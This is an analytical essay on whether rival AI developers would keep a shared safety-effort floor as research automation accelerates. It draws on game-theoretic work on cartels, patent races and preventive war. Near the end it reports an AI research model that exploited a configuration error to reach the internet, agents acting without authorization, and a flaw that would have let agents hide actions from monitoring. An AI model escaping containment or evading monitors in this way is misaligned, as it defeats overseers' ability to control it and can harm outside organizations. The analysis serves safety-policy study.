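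Labor and experiment compute are both growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The company's internal use of agent tokens grew much faster, about 22-fold in six months. Only part of the compute budget pays for experiments, but if even a modest share of the extra tokens represents real research labor, labor is growing faster than experiment compute. If σ is below 1, each further increase in agents then raises the gain from taking a safety team's chips and lowers the gain from taking its agents.

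## Why the temptation changes as full automation approaches

A developer deciding whether to break the floor has to weigh what it would gain now against what it would lose later. If Alder takes its safety team's chips and Birch finds out, Birch may abandon the floor too, and Alder would lose the benefits of future cooperation. The temptation therefore rises near the full automation threshold only if the gain from a breach grows faster than the value of the cooperation it would end.

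### Weighing a breach against future cooperation

In the earlier example, Alder gains 5 by breaching alone, but both developers end up at −8 if both breach. Suppose they face this choice every year, and Birch responds to any breach by abandoning the floor for good. Alder then gains 5 in the first year and is worse off by 8 in every later year than if both had kept the floor. Even one such year would outweigh the gain, unless Alder cared much less about next year than about this one. The general rule is:

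**keep the floor if: gain from a breach today < present value of the cooperation it would end**

Both sides of this comparison can grow as AI improves. Faster research makes a lead more valuable, but it may also raise the value of a month of cooperation, since a larger company has more to lose from an all-out race. If both values double, Alder has as much reason to keep the floor as before.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, apply this reasoning to two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. They show that the threat that both will race later can give both firms a reason to hold back now. The firms can sustain restraint more easily when they discount the future less. The model has no final date, so unless a disaster ends the game, the firms always have some future cooperation to lose.

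### Booms, growth and decline

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, where firms keep prices high together. Each firm could win customers by undercutting the others, but it would then face a price war. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) found that the temptation to undercut is often greatest when demand is high.

Their working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), explains why. Demand varies randomly, and all firms see its current level before setting prices. If N firms share the market equally, one that cuts its price slightly can take all of it and gain N − 1 times its usual profit. That gain rises with current demand. As punishment, prices then fall to cost for good. The resulting loss depends on average future demand, so it is the same in a boom as in a slump. When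 demand is high enough, the gain exceeds the loss.

The equivalent for AI developers would be a temporary jump in research productivity, such as the growth spurts described earlier. Suppose a breach is normally worth as much to Alder as five months of cooperation, and future cooperation is worth 15 months. If a spurt briefly makes progress four times as valuable, the breach is worth 20 months, which is more than 15, so Alder breaks the floor.

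In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms keep collusion from breaking down in a boom by lowering their price until undercutting no longer pays. Alder and Birch could similarly lower the floor during the spurt. If the gain from breaking the floor is proportional to the extra capabilities effort, they would have to reduce that extra effort from 25% to just under 19%, which means lowering the floor from 20% to a little under 16%. The agreement would survive, but they would do less safety work while research was unusually fast.

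The working paper also considers firms that can only choose between full cooperation and open competition. Their cooperation fails whenever demand is high enough. These failures make future cooperation less valuable, so cooperation also fails in some smaller booms that a flexible cartel would survive. A safety effort floor fixed at 20% resembles this case.

A rise that developers foresee has a different effect. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms' expectations change with the business cycle. Firms still gain most from cheating in booms, but they find it hardest to cooperate in recessions, when they would lose little profit from a price war. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

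That result suggests that if developers expect research productivity to keep rising, and the value of cooperation to rise with it, the floor is easier to sustain during the rise. The danger would be greatest when developers expect cooperation to lose its value, for example because one of them is about to win the market or because progress is about to slow. That could happen at full automation, but only if reaching it changes what comes afterward.

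The evidence for these models comes from industries very different from AI. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which occurred when demand was high, and to cement prices, which tended to fall in booms. These cases show that high demand can coincide with weaker cooperation on prices, but not how firms would behave if they had agreed on a split of research effort and expected years of rapid growth.

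A shortage of chips could also make growth less helpful to cooperation. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* finds that Haltiwanger and Harrington's result can reverse if firms have little capacity. In a growing market, firms that cannot serve every customer may earn good profits even in a price war, so they may lose less by cheating as demand rises. If Birch has no spare chips to serve Alder's customers, Alder could break the floor and keep most of its sales after Birch stops cooperating.

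Growth can also attract new competitors. Vasconcelos shows in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* that the prospect of entry may undermine cooperation before a newcomer arrives, because cheating and the punishment that follows can delay the newcomer's entry. An open race between Alder and Birch might similarly discourage a third developer that could have caught up while both kept the floor.

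### If both developers know the end date

Future cooperation can deter a breach only while enough of it remains. Suppose a breach is always worth as much to Alder as five months of cooperation at the current value. Cooperation becomes more valuable over time, so that each month is worth 4% more than the one before, even after discounting. The value of the future with n months left, measured in months of cooperation at the current value, is:

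**value of the future = 1.04 + 1.04² + … + 1.04ⁿ**

With 24 months left, Alder would gain 5 by breaching the floor but later lose 40.6, so it has a strong reason to keep the floor. With five months left, the loss is 5.6, which still exceeds the gain. With four months left, the loss is 4.4, and Alder breaches.

Birch can make the same calculation, so both developers know the floor will fail when four months remain. With five months left, they have no future cooperation to protect. The 5.6 months that would have deterred Alder from breaching will never happen, so Alder breaches then. The same reasoning applies with six months left, then seven, and so on back to the start. If both know the end date, the floor fails immediately, even though 24 months of cooperation would be worth eight times as much as a breach.

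This unraveling requires each developer to be sure that the other will reason the same way. Suppose Birch might keep the floor as long as Alder does, perhaps because its founders take their promise seriously. By breaching with 24 months left, Alder would gain 5 but risk losing cooperation worth up to 40.6. Alder would do better to wait if it saw more than about a one in eight chance that Birch was such a developer. This estimate ignores what Alder would lose if Birch breached first. A known end date therefore seriously threatens a floor but doesn't make immediate failure certain.

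Reasoning backward can even support restraint if firms prefer to stop when their rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. Once the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm would rather stop than continue alone. If each can see immediately when the other stops, either can safely stop first, knowing the other will follow, so neither firm goes beyond that point.

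Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, Alder prefers to breach even when Birch complies. Developers' public statements suggest that some see themselves as closer to those firms' position than to Alder's. The paper quotes Hassabis, who answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if it could gain a lead unnoticed.

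### If the contest could end in any month

Developers are more likely to face an uncertain end than a fixed date. Suppose there is a constant chance h each month that something settles the contest and makes further cooperation worthless. If its value would otherwise grow by a proportion g each month, the future is worth:

**q ÷ (1 − q), where q = (1 + g) × (1 − h)**

This holds as long as q is below 1. With 4% growth and a 10% chance each month that the contest ends, q is 0.936 and the future is worth 14.6 months, so Alder keeps to the floor. If the chance is 25%, the future is worth only 3.5 months and Alder breaches the floor. Alder starts to breach when the chance reaches about 20%, at which point the contest would last another five months on average.

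The table also shows what happens if the value of cooperation stays the same or falls. A breach is still worth five months.

| Monthly change in the value of cooperation | 10% chance of an end | 15% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | 14.6 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| 0% | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| −4% | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Developers have more reason to comply with the safety floor as cooperation becomes more valuable, but the chance that the competition will end matters more. A developer that expected its rival to win outright within a few months would still have little reason to comply.

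Current forecasts imply a much lower chance. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028, which is about 4% a month if spread evenly over two years. Even if that event ended the contest and the value of cooperation never grew, future cooperation would be worth 24 months of cooperation at its current value. But the monthly chance would probably rise as the event came closer, so developers could comply for some time and then stop.

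When developers stop keeping to the floor depends on whether they foresee the temptation rising. Suppose two developers know that the monthly chance of their interaction ending will jump from 10% to 25% in a year. Both then know that the floor will fail in a year, which is as damaging as a known end date, and the agreement unravels back to the present. A predictable rise in the gain from breaching can have the same effect. If that gain grows 10% a month and the value of cooperation grows 4%, with a 10% monthly chance of an end, the gain exceeds the value of future cooperation after about 19 months. If both developers can predict this, they have reason to breach long before then.

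The floor can therefore hold until shortly before full automation and then fail only if the rise in temptation is at least partly a surprise. Alder might learn from an internal test that its agents can suddenly do months of research unaided. Before that test, neither developer would have known when the danger would come, so both would still have had reason to protect their future cooperation.

Innovation may make cooperation harder in general. In *An Experiment on Innovation and Collusion*, Smyth found that prices in laboratory markets were higher when there was less innovation. This fits the idea that firms cooperate less when they might win by inventing something. But Smyth attributes the difference to participants in low-innovation markets having more shared experience of their market, so the experiment doesn't directly test that idea.

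### Whether full automation would end the contest

Crossing the threshold could end cooperation if the first developer to do so gained a decisive and lasting lead. Neither side would then gain from cooperating further, because the leader would no longer need it and the loser could no longer punish anyone.

Suppose Alder reaches full automation one month before Birch. Each makes 1.5 months of ordinary progress per calendar month before full automation, and four months of it afterward. Alder is therefore 1.5 months of ordinary progress ahead when it reaches full automation, and four months ahead when Birch does a month later. Full automation has made Alder's lead much more valuable, but Birch is still only one calendar month behind and now works at the same speed. If the gap then stays the same, the contest continues.

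To win outright, Alder would have to use its advantage to do something Birch could not undo. It might sign long contracts with most large customers, buy chips Birch needed, or help its government gain a lasting military advantage. If the acceleration exponent, x, were well above zero, the widening capability gap would give Alder more time to do so.

There may also be no single moment when AI takes over research. Agents could soon write almost all research code while people still choose which questions to study. In Tadepalli's model, progress can also start to accelerate before AI does every task. A developer that expects AI to take over the remaining tasks gradually has no obvious last month in which to breach the floor.

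Automated software research would not be the last threshold either. Better algorithms would still need chips, which factories have to build, and experiments would still take time. The first developer to automate its software research could later run short of chips while a rival with better access to them caught up. After the first threshold, both would know that they might need each other's cooperation again.

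A lab that falls behind has another way to catch up, which is to copy the leader's methods, unless the leader can keep them secret. A known end date is also unlikely, because METR's and Clark's forecasts of the timing are years apart.

These points suggest that full automation is more likely to raise the value of a lead than to end the contest. But developers act on what they expect, so the floor could fail if Alder and Birch both believed, even wrongly, that whoever reached full automation first would win for good.

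### Breaking the floor early

A developer that wants to be ahead at the threshold can start building its lead before the threshold is close. If Alder gained a calendar lead a year earlier, it would still have that lead at the threshold unless Birch had reduced it by copying.

Studies of patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery wins the prize, suggest another reason to act early. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to make rivals give up. A firm slightly behind expects the leader to match its efforts and finish first, so it would waste any further spending. Once the rival quits, the leader can slow down and still win.

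If the contest between Alder and Birch worked like this, a breach would be most tempting while the two were level, however far away the threshold was. A lead of a few days might win as much as a lead of several months. But this result depends on the follower not being able to leapfrog the leader. Leapfrogging may be possible if the race has several stages, or if the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay. AI development has both features, since each new generation of models offers another chance to get ahead and developers keep much of their research secret.

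The follower may also have a reason to keep going even if it cannot win. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, but a developer with the second-best model can still sell it. Giving up would mean losing those sales, so Alder could not count on a small lead to make Birch quit.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds chance to the race, so a firm that falls behind can still catch up. In the paper's main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. This suggests that the temptation to breach depends on how close the competitors are to each other as well as to the threshold. Leading US developers are usually only months apart, so by this measure they would already be under strong pressure.

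Experimental support for the model is limited. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tied competitors invested more when nearer the end, which fits the claim that temptation rises near the threshold. But participants generally invested more as they made progress, for reasons the experiment could not explain. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Real followers may therefore persist more than the theory predicts.

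A developer that fears falling behind may be the first to break the floor. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a declining state may start a war that both sides would prefer to avoid. The rising state would like to promise enough to keep the peace, but it will have reason to break that promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this, so it may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

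Suppose war destroys a fraction d of what the two states are fighting over, and the rising state's chance of victory will soon increase by Δ. If both care enough about the future, the declining state fights when:

**Δ × (1 − d) > d**

The left side is what it gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

An open race between Alder and Birch could follow the same logic. Suppose each would have a 50% chance of winning the market, and racing would destroy 10% of its value. Birch can expect 45% of the original value if it races now. But Alder will soon open a large data center that raises its chance to 70%. Alder could then expect 63% from racing and would not accept a smaller share to keep cooperating, which leaves Birch with at most 37%. Birch therefore breaks the floor first, even though Alder is the one about to pull ahead. If the data center raised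 Alder's chance by less than about 11 percentage points, Birch would do better to keep cooperating.

If one developer expected to reach full automation well before the other, the shift in their relative positions could be large enough to tempt the weaker one to break the safety effort floor. The danger would come before full automation, while the weaker developer could still compete. If Birch expected to reach it only a month after Alder and continue at the same pace, Birch would have much less to fear.

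Powell is cautious about how often this happens. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he notes that the condition seems to require very large shifts in power and that a side threatened with decline can often offset part of the shift by arming. Birch could similarly buy its own chips. The strongest statistical evidence comes from US state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to change. A few seats can decide who controls a legislature, so sudden shifts in power are easier to explain there than between companies.

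Alder might also prevent the breach by giving up part of its future advantage. Rising states sometimes do this by accepting demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programs, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why they don't do it more often. Alder could delay its data center or give Birch a share of its future profits. Transferring shares now would be more credible than promising to be generous later, because Birch would already own them when Alder became stronger.

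This assumes that Birch can see the shift coming. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a reply by Debs and Monteiro, who argue that preventive war depends on uncertainty about what a rival is building. They cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government began in the mistaken belief that Iraq had a nuclear program. AI developers use their best models internally before releasing them, so they may be just as uncertain about each other. Birch could break the floor to keep up with Alder, wrongly believing that Alder had built an automated research system.

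## What a firm risks by breaking the floor

In the earlier example, each breach of the floor adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers each company's payoff by 3, but the lead is worth more than that. If the danger were great enough, Alder would keep to the floor even if nobody could check. How much danger that takes depends on how fast developers can move and on what the danger comes from.

### How much danger restrains two firms

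In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

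Each firm's profit depends on both firms' capabilities:

**profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)**

With α at 2 and β at 1, a firm that raises its capability by 0.01 earns about 2% more, and its rival earns about 1% less. In the model, α is always larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

Each firm can race at full speed or pace itself to safety's speed. A racing firm gains capability faster than a pacing one by 1 − g. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because it gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. If only one firm changes its speed, its profit growth changes by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare the hazard with these two quantities.

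| Hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, faster growth is worth the danger even if the rival speeds up too, so neither firm would stick to pacing. Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that always races. Between the cutoffs, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races otherwise. Threats cannot sustain pacing below the lower cutoff. If each firm threatens to race forever once the other speeds up, the threat works only where both firms do at least as well under permanent pacing as under permanent racing.

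For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, since racing together adds only 0.5 to their growth. But a firm that expects its rival to race would lose 1 in growth by pacing and avoid a hazard of only 0.9, so it races too. In a version where the hazard rises with the distance beyond safety, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then races again earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Even that small difference is enough to make it race.

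These firms choose their speed rather than how to split their effort, so the model describes pacing more directly than a safety effort floor. The comparison still applies to a floor, because a developer that breaks one also speeds up. The firms care only about their own lost profits. Executives who also cared about everyone else's losses would hold back at a lower hazard.

### What faster research changes

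Fudenberg and Koh cap the firms' speed at 1. If AI agents raise the maximum speed to s and the hazard beyond safety is constant, the cutoffs become:

**lower cutoff = (s − g)(α − β), upper cutoff = (s − g)α**

The table applies this to the example. The extension is an illustration, not a result from the paper.

| Case | Maximum speed | Safety's speed | Hazard | Cutoffs | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
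| Before AI speeds up research | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Capabilities work twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 and 3 | Only racing |
| Safety also twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 and 2 | Only racing |
| Hazard also twice as high | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 and 2 | Racing or pacing |

When capabilities work becomes twice as fast, a racing firm grows more for the same danger, and pacing breaks down. In this example, a 40% speed-up is enough for that to happen. Estimates of how much AI has sped up progress so far range from 1.2 to 1.7 times, but the other numbers here are invented, so the example cannot show whether real developers have reached that point.

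Having AI speed up safety work by the same factor does not help enough, because capability then grows faster than safety by 1 per unit of time instead of 0.5. Racing still brings twice as much extra growth as before, while the hazard is unchanged. This weakens the hope that automated safety research will keep developers' incentives in balance just by keeping up with automated capabilities research.

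If the hazard doubles too, both outcomes become possible again. The last case is the first with everything happening twice as fast, so the firms face the same choice in half the time. Even without faster safety work, a hazard of 1.8 would lie between the cutoffs of 1.5 and 3. So whether automation makes a breach more tempting depends heavily on whether danger rises with the speed of research.

### Risk per month and risk per step

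Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up month by month, because someone could misuse the model, or it could escape its developer's control, in any month that it is running. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

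In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which contains only state hazard, a firm that moves twice as fast faces half as much danger at each level of capability because it spends half as long there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue similarly that faster development can lower the total risk for society as a whole by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero, because some risky technology already exists and further progress may provide solutions. That argument is about growth across all technology, whereas a developer that breaks a safety effort floor speeds up the risky part by taking effort from the part that provides solutions.

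With pure step hazard, moving faster does not lower the hazard per unit of capability. If each unit carries a hazard of 0.9, a firm that moves at speed 2 faces a hazard of 1.8 per unit of time, as in the last row of the table.

The real risk may be a mixture of the two kinds. Gan assumes that they contribute equally when labs develop at full speed, though no measurement shows what the real mixture is. Doubling the speed then raises the hazard in the example from 0.9 to 1.35. If safety work also doubles its speed, both outcomes are possible, because 1.35 lies between the cutoffs of 1 and 2. If safety work stays at its old speed, the lower cutoff is 1.5, so only racing remains. With mixed risk, the possible outcomes therefore depend heavily on whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work.

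Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models step hazard alone, in which the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it, as if disaster struck when capability crossed some unknown line. Once both firms stop developing for good, they can keep earning profits from what they have built without further risk.

If firms can see immediately when a rival stops, they go at least as far as the point where a monopolist would stop, and no further than the point where each would rather stop than continue alone. Under the profit formula above, both points fall where the hazard per unit of capability reaches α. Speed doesn't affect this condition, because a faster firm accumulates both profit and danger at a higher rate. If the model is right about the source of the danger, automation makes firms reach the stopping point sooner but gives them no reason to go past it.

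The result depends on firms trusting each other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh allow for a rival that is a "crazy type" and never stops, and for delays in news of a stop. In their worked example, stopping together is worth over eight times as much as racing forever, so even a little trust can lead firms to stop. If news takes two units of time to arrive on average, their formulas imply that the firms are certain to race until disaster only if each sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between about 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race forever. Above about 17%, endless racing between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows.

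Delays in learning what a rival has done make matters worse even for firms that trust each other completely. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and if that takes too long, both may race forever. Pacing is also harder to sustain in a version of the *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* model where firms hide their progress until they release an AI system.

### When a breach slows safety down

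A developer that moves its safety team to capabilities work slows the progress that makes its own growth safe. This is the most direct effect of breaking a safety effort floor, and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models leave it out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do.

This gives a firm a reason to keep the floor, and the model misses that reason. When both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), so faster safety work lets them earn more without danger. At the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in the example, cutting safety's speed from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the value of pacing by 9%. A breach could also remove the conditions for restraint. If both firms stopped all safety work and g fell to zero, the cutoffs would rise from 0.5 and 1 to 1 and 2. Racing would then be the only outcome left at a hazard of 0.9.

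However, the model has a single safety level that both firms share. If Birch's research protects Alder too, Alder can cut its own safety work and still get much of the benefit. A firm has more to lose by cutting safety work that mainly protects its own AI systems, which is more plausible for monitoring and testing than for published research.

Gan's model shows roughly how large the loss could be, because safety knowledge in the model depends on the share of compute that goes to safety. The model follows three labs from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. When a lab devotes 5% of its compute to safety, half of its safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Knowledge gained at any time lowers the hazard at every later level of capability.

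Suppose each lab must put at least 25% of its compute into safety, and one lab cuts its share to zero for four months. During that time, it learns less than a third as fast as before. The learning it misses makes its hazard at any later date about 47% higher than it would have been. If most of the danger is still ahead, the chance that the labs avoid a catastrophe falls from about 46% to 41%. That reduces the expected value of every lab, including the one that broke the floor, by about 11%.

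The gain from breaking the floor is smaller. With Gan's elasticity of 0.5 for research compute, a lab that raises its research share from 50% to 75% of compute moves about 22% faster, which puts it 0.9 months ahead after four months. Under the calibration, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.8% of a lab's value, so the lead is worth about 2.5%. On these numbers, the lab would lose by breaking the floor. It would gain only if the probability of catastrophe with the floor in place were below about 15% instead of 54%, assuming the lead's value stayed the same.

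This calculation probably overstates the deterrent. It assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe when labs develop at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and treats 75% as the top of a range. If developers believed this figure and the assumed benefit of safety work, they would already want to spend far more than 5% of compute on safety. Anthropic reportedly spends 6%, which suggests that it sees less danger, doubts that extra safety compute would help so much, or fears falling behind more than Gan assumes.

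Gan's results also show that a floor reduces the risk only partly, even when every lab keeps it. A 25% safety share for every lab lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule that slows capabilities research lowers it to 4.1%, mainly by lengthening the period from 18 months to 69. With only a floor, the labs still compete for the prize, so they have reason to hurry.

### Disagreement and more than two developers

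In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that Alder puts it at 0.4 and Birch at 0.9, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Alder thinks racing pays whatever Birch does, so it speeds up, and Birch is forced to follow. The agreement lasts only if the firm with the lower estimate still thinks the hazard is too high for racing to pay while the other firm holds back.

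People who work on recursive self-improvement seem to have real, deep disagreements about its dangers. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which AI should be allowed to design its own successors. The members' proposals ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that AI would not send probes across the universe. Conitzer thinks the proposals varied because the members were picturing different outcomes. If people who work on the subject cannot agree on what the danger is, rival companies may find it hard to agree on how serious it is.

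More developers would make restraint harder still. In Gan's model, each lab counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would destroy them all, so with more labs, each one ignores a larger share of the damage. Each lab also has more rivals to beat. According to Gan's summary, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that an industry puts more of its resources into speed when they are divided among more firms.

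### Whether a second breach adds to the danger

A developer's response to a rival's breach depends on whether breaching too would make things worse. Conitzer shows this with a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, where AI designs better AI. A party gets a benefit of 1 from starting the process, and each process started does expected damage r to both parties.

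If the damage adds up, the game depends on r. At r = 1/4, both parties start and are better off than if neither had. At r = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, starting hurts even the party that does it, so neither starts.

In the other extreme case, two processes are no more dangerous than one, because such AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. At r = 3/2, neither party wants to go first, but once one has started, the other might as well follow, since doing so adds no danger. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Conitzer compares it to two neighbors who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one neighbor lights candles, the other is no safer for not lighting any.

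The same distinction matters for Alder and Birch, whose risks add up in the original example. Suppose the risk from a breach lowers each company's payoff by 9 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged. If the risks still add up, breaking the floor leaves Alder worse off by 1 whatever Birch does, and both companies keep it. But if a second breach adds no further risk, Alder is better off by 8 if it breaks the floor after Birch does. The floor can then survive only as long as each company believes the other is keeping it. A false rumor of a breach could end it, even though neither company wants to be first.

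Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the second case further and argues that a larger catastrophe would not slow the race. Suppose deploying a powerful system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two companies 100, and otherwise earns the first company to deploy 10. Going first has an expected value of −12 and letting the rival go first has one of −20, so each company wants to be first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. If the disaster cost each company 1,000 instead, both values would be far lower, but going first would still be better by 8. Tan calls the conditions under which companies deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the cost of disaster grows.

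Tan reaches a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh because in Tan's argument the rival goes ahead in any case. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the more advanced firm creates danger, so it can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. Tan's argument therefore applies little to a developer whose rivals are keeping the floor, and more to one convinced that they have already broken it.

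A May 2026 preprint concerns states that must choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare the cost of losing control of AI with the value of winning safely. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If two states are level, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas give the following thresholds:

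| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it.

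Companies may be less likely than states to reach these thresholds. A state could lose its whole population, which might be many times worse than missing the prize. A company that counts only money can lose no more than it is worth. If winning is worth more than the company's present value, the cost of catastrophe is below 1 on this scale, and two evenly matched companies competing for everything would race. The people who run a company may value their own lives and reputations much more than its shares, which would make a catastrophe worse for them. The model also has only one round, so it leaves out the threat of losing future cooperation.

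### Safety work that a developer needs for itself

Even a developer that ignored the risk of catastrophe would lose revenue by giving up safety work, because customers pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses. It assumes that only those businesses bear the cost of safety failures, and that the provider faces no liability or loss of reputation. The provider may still invest in safety, because a safer model saves its customers money and the provider can gain part of that saving when they negotiate the price of access.

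A developer that uses agents for its own research is directly harmed when they fail. Suppose Alder has 1,000 research agents, with 800 on capabilities and 200 on safety. If it moves all 200 safety agents to capabilities for 120 days, it can do 25% more capabilities work. But if a safety failure forces it to switch off every agent for 24 of those days, it does only as much capabilities work as it would have by keeping the floor and avoiding the shutdown.

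Better agents do not change this break-even point, because they make both the extra work and the lost days more valuable. But automation does change how much of a developer's research a shutdown would stop. When people did nearly all the work, a developer could switch off its agents and carry on. As agents do more of the work, a shutdown comes closer to halting research altogether, so automation raises the value of safety work to the developer itself as well as the value of a lead.

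OpenAI had such a shutdown in autumn 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model took advantage of a configuration error in September and reached the internet to a limited extent. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* indicates that the pause also covered evaluation and internal use of these models, so OpenAI lost research tools as well as training time.

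NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, while other reports give 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 29 days by the first date or 11 by the second. Either would be large compared with the lead of roughly two weeks that a firm would gain by completely breaching a 20% floor for four months, with λ at 0.5.

The pause probably slowed OpenAI's progress less than its length suggests. Researchers could not use the most capable models internally, so they would have had fewer other uses for their chips than during the August restrictions on Astra, but people and older models could still work. OpenAI also used the time to strengthen its defenses. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws nobody had known about.

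The episode is weaker evidence that breaking a floor would cause such pauses. Nobody has shown that OpenAI had cut its safety work beforehand, and a developer that keeps a floor can also make a configuration error. Only the added risk of a pause counts against breaking the floor. If a breach raised the chance of a 24-day shutdown from 10% to 40%, Alder would on average lose about a third of the extra work it hoped to gain, so it would still benefit from the breach. The floor would also have to cover work that prevents this kind of error, since better research on models' goals would not have fixed the configuration.

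Some of the relevant work is clearly the kind a safety team does. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A developer that moved its monitoring team to capabilities work would be less likely to find such a flaw before an agent did.

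Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks is longer than either estimate for OpenAI. It suggests that at least one leading developer sometimes values safety more than a month's lead. But Anthropic chose the delay and could use the time to prepare for the run, so the delay does not measure how much a developer loses through weak safety.

Tan predicts that disasters short of a global catastrophe will not deter developers, because the first to succeed would still take the prize. OpenAI's pause partly fits this prediction. The company stopped training at once but resumed within weeks, with tighter security and no internet access for the models in training. A developer that expects such incidents has a reason to protect its security and monitoring teams, but less reason to protect research whose benefits come only years later or go mainly to others.

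Liability could change that by making a company pay for more of the harm it causes. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. In Tan's model, liability removes the incentive to deploy at an expected loss once it reaches twice the cost that the disaster imposes on each company. Courts could not collect from a company that the catastrophe had destroyed, so Tan relies on the threat of liability to discourage unsafe deployment.

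## How detection time and the terms of the agreement change the gain

Rivals can respond to a breach only once they know about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic pacing model, each firm sees the other's progress at once, so if one firm speeds up, its rival soon stops holding back. Real developers train and use models privately before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which each new model stays hidden for a fixed time, L, before release. During this detection lag, a firm can build a lead while its rival still believes both are pacing.

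### The longest lag that pacing can survive

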